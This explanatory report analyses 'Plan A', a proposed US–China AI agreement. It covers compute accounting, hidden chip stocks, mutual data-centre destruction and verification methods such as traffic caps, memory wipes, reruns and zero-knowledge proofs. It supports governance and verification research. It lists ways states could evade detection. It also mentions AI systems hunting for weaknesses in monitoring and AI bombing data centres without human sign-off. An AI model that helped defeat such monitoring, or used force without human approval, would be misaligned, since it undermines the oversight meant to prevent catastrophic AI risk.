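The group sees risks in waiting too long before the handover. A slower timetable would give the agreement more time to collapse, as New START did, and a secret project more time to succeed. Better chips and algorithms might also eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware, and inspectors couldn't find every machine of that size.

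### What each side declares, opens and stops

Both countries would have to account for all their AI chips, including ones not yet made. New chips are easier to account for because so few companies design or make them. The two governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors in the factories would check that the chips went to those customers.

To account for existing chips, the governments would begin with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the remaining chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Google, the largest owner, has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

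Nearly all the chips would then go to licensed data centres, which the group calls whitesites. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training models and selling their services, but only there. Each country could send auditors to the other's sites, where monitoring equipment would show whether the chips were being used for forbidden work. Other countries could join as observers with little say, and in return they would get access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

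According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, companies could look for new algorithms but would have to publish them, and the consortium of participating countries would decide which were too dangerous to use. Developers would have to stop using banned methods and stop training above the ceiling, but they could keep buying chips. Computing capacity would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040.

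Gan's model suggests that such growth makes a pause harder to keep, but the AI Futures Project allows it deliberately. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group explains that it adds compute and restricts algorithms so that legitimate projects advance by means a cheat can't copy. A secret project could use leaked algorithms, but it would still need chips from a factory. Growth through hardware may also be safer, because with plenty of compute developers can use very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning humans can't follow.

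### The chips that inspectors would miss

The group has estimated how much compute China could hide without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China started diverting chips a year before the deal, did so competently, and faced a competent American effort to stop it. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million that exist in the scenario at the start of 2029.

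| Hidden share | Of the stock at the end of 2025 (20 million) | Of the projected stock in September 2026 (42 million) | Of the scenario's stock in early 2029 (200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, low end | 20,000 | 42,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.75%, median | 150,000 | 315,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1.4%, high end | 280,000 | 588,000 | 2.8 million |

The median share of the September 2026 compute stock could repeat GPT-4's training in a little over a day if it ran at a third of peak speed.

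Astral Codex Ten says inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% hidden, slightly more than the high end of the interval. It also says that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in whitesites, but this doesn't follow, because the interval describes a share of the world's compute. In the scenario, China has about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, so a hidden 1.4% of the world's compute would equal about 17.5% of China's.

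The estimate also depends on China starting only a year ahead. The plan has been public since July 2026, so a government that took it seriously could start sooner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, was about 3.3% of the world's stock. American investigators might be able to trace many of these chips, so they are not all hidden in the plan's sense. But the amount diverted is already above the plan's high end, and inspectors would have to find most of it.

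Growth in legitimate compute would make a hidden stock less important. If the world's stock grew a hundredfold, a fixed cache of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would fall from 0.75% of the total to 0.0075%. But the cache could still do as much computing as before, and published research would help its owners use it better. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need a little over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability as AI improves AI. The scenario's deal runs for 11 years before the restart, which leaves little margin for error.

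A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* questioned this calculation. In *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, the leading company used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to produce Agent-5, its most advanced system. 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do that much arithmetic in about 17 months at the 30% utilisation the commenter cited. The commenter also asked whether a covert project might invent an architecture that works more like the brain.

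The reply was that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leaders use have been rare, and that nothing in Plan A would make them more likely. This answers the second question better than the first. A hidden project would need the methods as well as the arithmetic, and finding them takes many experiments, but the deal's openness would give it some of those methods without the experiments. The group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. It also thinks hidden projects would be much more dangerous if the deal began after AI had automated coding, which in the scenario happens a year after the deal begins.

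### How development would stay reversible

In Plan A, "reversible" refers mainly to the compute built after the deal begins, not to today's stock. If the deal fails, the parties are supposed to destroy that new compute, according to 80,000 Hours. This would return the world to its position in 2029, when the scenario's stock is nearly five times the one projected for September 2026.

To make the threat believable, the group proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and need the same messages from the United States. A country that caught the other cheating would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres. Chip factories and robots would be in special economic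 zones that are also exposed to attack, so that a violator could not use them to rebuild.

Each country would keep chips equal to its pre-deal stock in cold storage, beyond its rival's reach, so that it would have something to restart with if the agreement collapsed.

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Share of compute in cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

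Destroying the compute would reverse only the hardware buildup. Chinese companies would still have the published algorithms, and China would most likely also have caught up in chip technology. Forethought fears that this could help China win a race after the deal failed, which could lead to a single global dictatorship. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

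Failing to destroy the new chips would be much worse, because it would leave very little time to respond to an intelligence explosion. The stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

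### Whether a country would carry out the threat

With so little time, the other side would have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres almost immediately. Meanwhile, the violator could send out its model weights and new algorithms, secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, or fly in troops to defend the sites. It might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. Forethought suggests keeping each country's forces far from its own data centres and blocking AI models worldwide from helping to find such weaknesses.

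The greatest risk it describes is that the injured country wouldn't act. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects retaliation. Here the same fear would protect the violator, since a country that destroyed its rival's data centres could expect to lose its own. The attack would also have to include factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

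The threat is less credible from China than from the United States. In 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States. After mutual destruction, only the compute in cold storage would remain, and China would have a tenth as much as the United States. China would therefore lose most of its relative position by punishing the United States for breaking the deal, while the United States would improve its relative position by punishing China.

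Forethought considers letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without asking a human. That might prevent hesitation, but it would make mistakes more dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that vulnerable data centres could provoke sabotage, seizure or a first strike during a false alarm. Countries can hide or protect some nuclear weapons from attack, but these data centres would be deliberately easy to destroy, so their owners might feel they had to use them before losing them. Friedman also objects to treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient places to put hostages, because they are sovereign countries with interests of their own.

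Forethought leans towards doing the opposite at first, which means halting the construction of chips and factories and letting capability grow slowly through better software. The countries could add hardware later if they found it safer, whereas abandoning Plan A's approach would require them to destroy data centres and factories that their economies had come to depend on. The drawback is that software is more likely to leak to hidden projects. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that a version limiting compute instead of algorithms would be more enforceable than its own plan and is worth working out. This suggests that letting the stock of compute grow is a bet on safer models and fewer leaks, and that parties who want to reduce compute could reject that bet and still keep the inspections.

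### Why either country would stay in

Even with perfect inspections, a country would learn only whether its rival was complying. Friedman argues that inspections wouldn't give either country a reason to stay in the deal once its leaders or the balance of power changed. Both governments may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the ceiling and who inspects sites linked to the military.

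Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks Washington would reject those concessions, while Beijing would regard a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Chinese leaders might also understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

Part of the AI Futures Project's answer is that the scenario deliberately assumes unusually wise American leaders. The group wanted to know what good decisions could achieve, while requiring China to act in its own interests. China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. The argument for the United States is that racing is even more dangerous than losing its lead. An American government that considered the danger moderate would have little reason to agree to a tie.

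The authors don't expect the plan to be adopted. Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3–15% chance, and that the group puts the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years of a deal at about 48%. If the risk were the same every year, the agreement's chance of failing would be about one-third before the 2035 pause and just over one-half before 2040. The group argues that political will for a deal may grow as AI affects more of life, though by then it may be too late.

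Domestic politics could also hinder the plan. An American president can't simply command private laboratories and data centres for a decade, because Congress controls funding, courts protect property and the Senate must approve formal treaties. Friedman thinks the scenario assumes that the United States can direct industry as China does and that China's institutions are as open as America's. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the possibility that a government frightened enough to make the deal would take over the AI companies.

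*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains in great detail how to make compute visible but has no procedures for making decisions about running the deal. The ceiling on capability would require such decisions, because two countries could agree on exactly what every chip was doing and still disagree about whether the next model was safe enough to train. Friedman would start with narrower obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side could withdraw, along with a way to settle disputes. Plan A would then be a distant possibility at the end of a gradual process.

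### First declarations and unfinished equipment

Astral Codex Ten describes the deal as "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each country expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies that the countries would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules for judging evidence.

Public estimates are far too imprecise to check the declarations. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. At the plan's high end, China could hide 280,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the plan's comparison, which is less than a tenth of the width of that interval. Factory and sales records should narrow the range considerably, and the AI Futures Project relies on them for its accounting. But these records are weakest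 for smuggled and resold chips, which a cheat would be most likely to use.

The equipment for the whitesites is also unfinished. Friedman reports that the group's own verification assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The same applies to protection against side channels, which are indirect ways of getting information out of a system. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to monitoring about 99% of the world's compute in roughly three years.

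Astral Codex Ten expects the necessary technology to take one to two years to prepare. If that is right, a deal in 2029 is possible only if main development begins by 2027 or 2028, before the scenario's political leaders have decided to negotiate. The estimate may not include the time needed for two hostile governments to test the finished equipment and for it to be installed in data centres around the world. The AI Futures Project is looking for researchers to work on verification and has considered large cash prizes for research that improves the plan.

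## Confining data centres to inference

Plan A would let licensed data centres keep training models under a ceiling. A stricter agreement could ban training entirely and let them only serve users. The chips would still earn money, but the rival would need evidence that the chips were only serving users.

Training and inference differ most clearly in how much the chips communicate. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model. Each group of chips processes different data and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust every weight. The groups then combine their gradients and update the model, and they repeat this many thousands of times. In inference, each copy of the model runs independently, and its inputs and outputs are mostly text.

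Data centres hold their chips in racks, and most racks connect to two networks. The backend network carries gradients and other bulky data between racks. The frontend network carries prompts, answers and occasionally model files. *Inference Requirements*, by the network equipment maker Juniper, describes the same split, in which training loads the backend and inference consists mainly of requests and responses.

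Other signs of training are less reliable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, rates identifying training by the number of chips it occupies as having low feasibility, because a state controls all its own workloads and can divide a large one into pieces that look harmless. Traffic inside a server may not help either, since training and inference both spread a model over several chips. Chips' readings of their own activity are less reliable because the owner controls the hardware.

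Researchers have therefore proposed four measures, several of which appear in Plan A: limiting data flow, wiping memory, recording traffic and checking it with reruns, and using zero-knowledge proofs. In 2026 a reviewer who disclaimed expertise assessed Plan A's versions of these measures online, and people working on verification replied with corrections.

### Limits on data flow

Removing the backend network, the obvious first step, might barely slow training on its own, because the frontend network is also fast. The reviewer puts the backend at about 4 terabytes (TB) a second per rack and the frontend at about 1 TB a second. Both figures came from ChatGPT and have wide margins of error. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model has a 1 TB gradient, which the frontend network could send in about a second.

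The verifier would therefore also cap the frontend network. ChatGPT estimated that a typical rack doing inference sends and receives a few megabytes (MB) a second, so the reviewer suggests a cap of 10 MB a second. At that speed, one gradient would take

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

Calculating the gradient takes about ten seconds, according to another of the chatbot's estimates. Training that exchanges a full gradient at every step would then run about 10,000 times slower.

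Developers have published training methods that need much less communication, because each rack trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally shares compressed changes. The reviewer scaled up the published figures for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained this way, and estimated a slowdown of only about tenfold at the same cap. This extrapolation is crude, because Covenant-72B used 20 copies while a frontier data centre would need thousands, and nobody has compared the model with an identical one trained normally. The cap could therefore slow training by a factor of 10 to 10,000, depending on how well these methods work at the frontier.

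*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from Lucid Computing, a company working on verification, proposes a more elaborate design. The operator divides the data centre into pods just large enough to serve today's biggest models. The example pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips with 13.5 TB of fast memory. A device limits each pod's outside traffic to 125 MB a second, and a router sends every request to a random pod, which makes it hard for pods to work together.

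Lucid Computing estimates that training a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times its assumed frontier size, would take at least 350 times as much chip time under these limits, and more probably 1,000 to 10,000 times. Part of the difficulty is memory, because training has to store not only each weight but also its gradient and the running averages that guide later updates. *LLM training*, a set of technical notes, puts this at about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. A model of 60 trillion parameters would then need 960 TB, the memory of 71 pods. A leaner method that uses 8 bytes per parameter would still need 36 pods.

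The design is weaker against training models small enough to fit in a single pod. With the leaner method, a model of one trillion parameters would fit, since it needs 8 TB. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models below the current frontier and for entirely new training methods. An AI research tool produced the slowdown estimates, and nobody had built the design or tried to defeat it when the company published it. The estimates also depend on the cap, and raising it tenfold would cut the minimum slowdown from a factor of 350 to 35.

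Users of text services should hardly notice either cap. Lucid Computing calculates that a fully loaded pod takes in 5–6 MB of text a second, but 30–60 MB a second if many requests contain images. A cap of 10 MB a second would restrict services that process many images, and agents that operate a computer by watching its screen could need still more. Loosening the cap for these uses would also make it easier to train models.

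The pods could run only inference. If a model called for a web search, a program outside the pod would do the search and send the result back as a new request. Developers could no longer fine-tune or debug models inside the pods.

Limits on data flow expose few secrets because the devices measure how much data passes and don't need to read it. The limits also require little trust, since each side could put its own device on the same cable. Inspectors would still have to check the machines for undeclared connections, including wireless ones.

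### Memory wipes

Even a connection capped at 10 MB a second can deliver 864 gigabytes (GB) to a rack in a day. Memory wipes are meant to stop a new model from building up this way. The operator overwrites everything in the rack's memory, proves that it has done so, and reloads only weights that both sides have approved. Any training progress on the rack is lost unless a copy was sent out through the capped link, and that copy has to return by the same link. If the rack is wiped every hour, at most 36 GB can return between wipes.

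Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to prove the wipe without trusting the operator's hardware. The verifier sends a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough further numbers, called labels, to fill its memory. Each label depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

L(n) is the label at position n, and p₁ to pₖ are the earlier positions it depends on. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.

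The verifier then asks for labels at random positions and expects each answer within a millisecond. If the machine has stored something else in place of a label, it has to recalculate the label. In Amodo Design's tests on ordinary memory, the processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, while recalculating a label took at least 65,536. A correct answer in time shows that the label was already in memory. The machine has to fill all its memory at once, because otherwise it could move data to a part that was not yet full.

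Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory and all of an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaled up to a compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, the results imply that wiping it would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. These are corrected figures, because the first version of the report left out part of a security requirement.

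Including the disks raises the estimate to about 24 hours, a figure extrapolated from a test in which Amodo Design filled a single 1 TB drive. The drive had an advertised speed of 4,000 MB a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GB, and filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. The estimate assumes that a GB200 system would fill its 15 TB of disks one after another at the same rate. Writing to several drives at once might be much faster, and the company planned to investigate this.

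The amount of memory that would survive a wipe is also disputed. The reviewer assumed that the figures in Amodo Design's table were for single devices and concluded that over 100 TB would remain in a full rack, mostly spare storage in the drives that ordinary software can't reach. Amodo Design expects less than about 1 GB to remain once it has built a minimal operating system for the purpose, but this figure is a goal rather than a measurement, and the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of memory. A contributor to Plan A suggested keeping disks out of the racks, which would remove most of the leftover storage and bring the wipe back to about 43 minutes.

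Without disks, a daily wipe would take up 3% of a tray's time, plus the time to reload the model. An hourly wipe would take up more than 70%. The method exposes no secrets, because the machine returns only numbers that the verifier can calculate anyway. The verifier needs a trusted clock close to the machine, and assurance that no other computer is supplying the answers. Network switches also have memory, which Amodo Design hasn't yet worked out how to wipe.

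Neither Amodo Design nor the reviewer estimates how much wipes alone would slow training. The reviewer sees wipes mainly as an addition to limits on data flow.

### Recorded traffic and reruns

Caps and wipes make training harder but don't show what a data centre computes. To check that, the verifier can use devices called network taps to record all the traffic entering and leaving a group of racks. It later picks some answers at random and has another computer recompute them from the recorded inputs. If an answer came from the declared model, the result should be the same.

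Random sampling works here much as it does for sealed nuclear containers, because a training run would need a great many false reports. If the verifier rechecks each computation with probability p, the chance that it misses all of n false ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

In the reviewer's example, the replay computer has 1% of the data centre's compute and needs ten times as much compute as the original chips for each computation, so it can recheck one computation in a thousand.

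| False reports | Chance that the verifier finds none of them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

If a data centre handled a billion requests and its operator lied about one in 100,000, the operator would make 10,000 false reports, and the verifier would almost certainly find at least one. The agreement would also have to limit the size of each computation. Otherwise the operator could do a lot of training in a single very large computation, which the verifier's sample would probably miss.

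Reruns work only if honest computations give the same result twice. AI chips round their numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally a word in the answer. Developers can fix the order, but this slows the computation. One reply to the reviewer cited a 5% slowdown that the AI company Thinking Machines reported for its own system and a "minimal" one that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its own.

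Independent tests have used smaller models. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced stretches of fine-tuning bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The reruns used the same type of chip and the same software as the original runs, but a rival state might insist on different chips.

The choice of replay computer also affects what each side can learn. If the verifier supplies the computer, it can read the program it is rerunning, but the computer also handles the operator's model, methods and users' conversations. The operator can limit how fast data can leave the room. At one kilobit a second, a model of a trillion bytes would take about 250 years to leak, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new algorithm would take 80 seconds. If the operator supplies the computer, its secrets are safe, but the verifier can't see what the program does.

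Reading the program may also fail to show whether it trains a model, because no general method can determine this for every possible program. The contributor to Plan A replied that the parties would approve a list of inference programs and models in advance. The verifier would then only have to check that an answer came from something on the list.

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a test that a verifier can apply without reading the program. They call a workload compartmentalised if it splits into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of arithmetic. Inference naturally has this structure, and they argue that frontier training can't have it.

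One author explained the difference in a reply to the reviewer. An answer of a million tokens (words or parts of words) can be reproduced from the frozen model and about 2 MB of input. Training on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much input. A developer could divide the run into small steps, but each step has to start from the state the previous one left. For Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, that state would be 10 to 20 TB, or 5 to 10 million times the input needed to reproduce the answer.

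Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre couldn't pass their test during a frontier training run even with algorithms designed for the purpose. The reviewer found the idea promising but had not yet worked out whether it succeeds. The margins are so large that a better training method would matter only if it reduced them enormously.

### Equipment that neither side has to trust

Each side would distrust a tap or replay computer that contained the other's chips. A manufacturer can tamper with a chip during production in ways almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

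*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a system without mutually trusted chips that technicians could add to existing data centres. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

A splitter copies the light in the cable at the edge of a pod, and a tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the traffic but would change if the traffic did. The tap sends only these hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic and recalculates the hashes, so it would notice if the tap sent out anything else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a tap of this kind, in which processors that are not mutually trusted check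 the same hashes.

The verifier can later challenge any of the hashes. The operator must then bring the matching traffic into a sealed room inside the data centre. If the traffic is missing or doesn't fit its hash, the operator fails the check. At least three computers in the room rerun the computation: one the operator trusts, one the verifier trusts and one from a third party. A result leaves the room only if all of them agree, and by default it lists only the hashes they checked.

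Each of these computers has two parts, because fast AI chips are too complicated to trust fully even at home. A fast machine does the arithmetic, and a very simple one compares the result with the operator's claim. The fast machine never receives the operator's claim, so it can't repeat the expected answer.

Cankaya doesn't think the system has to be perfect, because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to evade every check. Deciding how to respond to a mismatch is harder, because it could come from cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. If every fault counted as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if operators could always blame a fault, the checks would deter nobody. The parties would need to learn the equipment's normal error rate and agree on an investigation procedure before relying on the checks.

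*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) describes a different approach, a mutually verified data centre, where both sides would check the hardware before trusting it with confidential computations. Several computers would then not need to check each other, but both sides would have to be satisfied with the same chips. Cankaya thinks research should put much less effort into general-purpose chips that two rivals could both trust.

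Nobody has built the retrofit yet, but Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Much of a data centre's ordinary traffic has nothing to do with answering users, so it is still unclear how much of the traffic could be explained by reruns. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that participants at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a first version made of add-on devices and a closely guarded verification cluster. Building checks into the chips instead would take more than two years, according to an estimate based on conversations with chip companies.

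### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to show that a recorded answer came from an approved model while keeping the model's weights secret. Taps would still have to record the traffic, but the parties wouldn't need the sealed room, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust the chips that produced the proof. Cankaya keeps this as a second option in case the technique matures.

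Producing the proofs takes a great deal of computing. The reviewer ran an experiment in which proving the generation of one token took over a million times as long as the original computation. The models and inputs were tiny, and the proof hid the model's weights but not its architecture.

Sampling makes this cost more bearable. If an operator sets aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs that cost a million times as much as the original work, it can prove

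0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = one token in a billion

An operator that cheated could expect to produce about a billion false tokens before the verifier challenged one. The contributor to Plan A had thought the proofs would take too much computation, but acknowledged in a reply that they had overlooked the effect of sampling.

A billion false tokens could amount to about 30 TB of hidden communication, nearly twice the training state of a trillion-parameter model, because each step also produces intermediate data (about 30 kilobytes for Kimi K3, according to ChatGPT). The reviewer's first assessment had put the total at a few gigabytes, which seemed harmless, and the reviewer corrected it after the discussion.

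The estimated overhead of proofs may be far too low. Specialists told the contributor that a proof would have to cover every earlier token in the conversation. With 10,000 earlier tokens, an operator could prove only one token in ten trillion. The reviewer replied that the proof could instead start from stored results that the operator had already committed to, but the exchange did not settle the question. Mistakes in how engineers specify a proof can also let an operator prove something false without anyone noticing.

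Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, want to apply zero-knowledge proofs to training. A developer could prove how much compute a run had used, whereas current rules rely on self-reporting. They think the overhead must stay below 10% for developers to accept it. Earlier systems worked only for inference or light fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion parameters. Proofs of training would be more useful for an agreement that capped training runs than for one that banned them.

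### How far training would slow

The four measures differ in what they cost and in how much is known about their effect.

| Measure | What the verifier relies on | Secrets at risk | Cost to inference | Estimated slowdown of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on data flow | Its own limiting devices and inspections | Amount of traffic | Small for text, larger for images and software tools | 10 to 10,000 times at 10 MB a second |
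| Memory wipes | Its own clock | None | 3% of running time for a daily wipe without disks | No separate estimate |
| Recorded traffic and reruns | Taps and a replay computer | Methods and user data, if the verifier's computer leaks | About 1% of compute, plus about 5% for repeatable results | Possibly over 1,000 times |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Taps and its own computer to check the proofs | Very few | 0.1% of compute in the reviewer's example | Similar to reruns, if the sample is large enough |

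The reviewer aims to slow training on monitored chips by a factor of 1,000 because Plan A's most optimistic estimate leaves 0.1% of the world's compute unmonitored. With any greater slowdown, hidden chips could do more training than all the monitored ones, so further limits on the monitored chips would achieve little. At the plan's median estimate of 0.75%, a slowdown by a factor of about 130 would reach this point. The verifier could therefore skip the most expensive precautions at declared sites unless it was also very good at finding hidden sites.

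*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* is more pessimistic about current prototypes. Its author concluded, after studying the question for about a week, that they might hardly slow training at all. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of the time attempting tasks. Those attempts are inference, so limits designed to permit inference also permit them.

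The author thinks any one of three stricter standards would probably be enough against current algorithms. The verifier could account for more than 95% of a site's computing or memory, wipe the memory every few minutes, or reduce the output that reruns can't explain to below 0.01%. Existing prototypes leave about 1% unexplained, and Amodo Design's 43 minutes is much too slow for the memory-wiping standard. Accounting for computing is difficult because inference often uses less than half of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Accounting for memory looks more practical to the author, who later expected prototypes of some of these methods within months.

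Developers could respond with new algorithms. The author guesses that this would take at least a year, but much less if AI systems were doing the research. Even if frontier training slowed down, other research might continue, because small models can train on a single rack. A data centre confined to inference can also still serve AI researchers, or run models that do the research themselves.

### Returning to training

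None of these measures alters the chips, so an owner could reverse the conversion. To train openly again, it would have to reconnect the backend network, remove the limiting devices and reload a saved training state. Loading the 16 TB state of a trillion-parameter model into a rack would take more than 18 days under a cap of 10 MB a second, but 16 seconds at 1 TB a second once the cap is removed.

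Reconnecting the network would take longest. No published test has measured how long, but xAI built its entire first Colossus data centre in 122 days, so technicians could probably refit stored cables and switches in days or weeks. If the agreement had left the cables in place and relied only on reruns, the site could return to training in hours.

If a data centre openly returned to training, the verifier would know almost immediately, because the taps would stop sending hashes or the reruns would stop matching. This early warning is more useful than the delay from recabling, which would take a few weeks and add little to the catch-up times in Gan's model. A leader that learned of the breakout on the first day would have nearly all of the catch-up time to respond.

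The parties could slow a return to training by destroying the backend switches and cables or handing them to monitors in another country. New data centres could omit the backend network. An owner that wanted to resume large training runs would then have to buy and install the equipment, and its rival could watch for the orders. Without such a step, Russia's objection to the American conversions under New START would apply to converted data centres too.

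## Undeclared compute: how it could be found, and what escaped earlier controls

Network taps, memory wipes and reruns work only at sites that inspectors know about. A party that wanted to keep training could obey the rules at those sites and train elsewhere on undeclared chips. Its rivals would have to find those chips from outside. Two earlier attempts to control computing hardware give some idea of how many they would miss.

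### What a hidden data centre gives away

Data centers can't easily avoid drawing power and giving off heat. Colossus 2 uses 946 megawatts for roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.8 kilowatts each. At that rate, a secret site with 150,000 H100-equivalents would need about 120 megawatts, and nearly all of it would leave the building as heat. A site with 3,700, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in 100 days, would need only about 3 megawatts, which is less than many ordinary factories use.

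*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five kinds of evidence a government could gather without the suspected country's permission, and ways to evade each.

| Evidence | What it could show | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Cooling units, deliveries of equipment, waste heat | Build underground; pump the heat into a large body of water |
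| Power use | More consumption than declared activity explains | Disguise the load; build inside a power station |
| Customs records | More chips arriving than declared sites need | Make chips at home; use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large or unusual payments for AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know | Keep the project small and secret |

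Power data may be hard to get because the suspected state usually controls its own grid. An outsider would need spies or its own meters. Wasil and colleagues think energy figures could be converted into a rough estimate of FLOP, but perhaps one accurate enough to catch only large violations.

Evading one detection method often leaves evidence for another. An underwater data centre would be invisible to satellites, but few companies have built one, and their employees could disclose it.

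Employees are a promising source of information about secret projects because AI projects have needed so many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would report it. With 30 carefully chosen people, the chance would be only 26%. AI systems that write code and run experiments make such small teams more practical.

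Money can encourage people to report undeclared compute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and in one 2016 case three people shared $83 million. Someone inside a secret government project risks much more than a bank employee, so a reward may not be enough. Inspectors could also meet staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence those staff. Interviews might expose a project even if nobody meant to reveal it, because people who have agreed on a lie can still contradict each other.

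### Why inspectors would combine six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises the possible checks into six layers. Each layer is a set of related methods that could, if fully developed, verify an agreement without the other layers. The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews. Its lead author also wrote the review of nuclear verification.

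| Layer | How it could deal with undeclared chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips refuse to do forbidden work, wherever they are | Existing chips may be too easy to hack and need replacing |
| Network taps | Tamper-proof servers stop working if they break the rules | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors track samples of chips from factory to disposal | Chips sold before the agreement are hard to trace |
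| Whistleblowers | Staff report a hidden site | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Staff give a site away by accident | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors would be installed only at declared sites, so Baker and colleagues pair them with other methods for finding hidden chips.

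One reason to combine layers is that one may catch a cluster that another misses. Suppose each layer had a 30% chance of catching a particular hidden cluster and the layers failed independently. A single layer would miss the cluster 70% of the time, but all six would miss it only 12% of the time. Hidden chips made before the agreement would have no locks, leaving only four layers and a 24% chance of a miss. The true chance would probably be higher, since a small, loyal staff would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

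Combining layers also makes each one harder to defeat. Altering chips to evade inspection requires engineers, any of whom could report it. But six layers at declared sites don't help if a cheat can build elsewhere. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the part of the system least likely to catch it.

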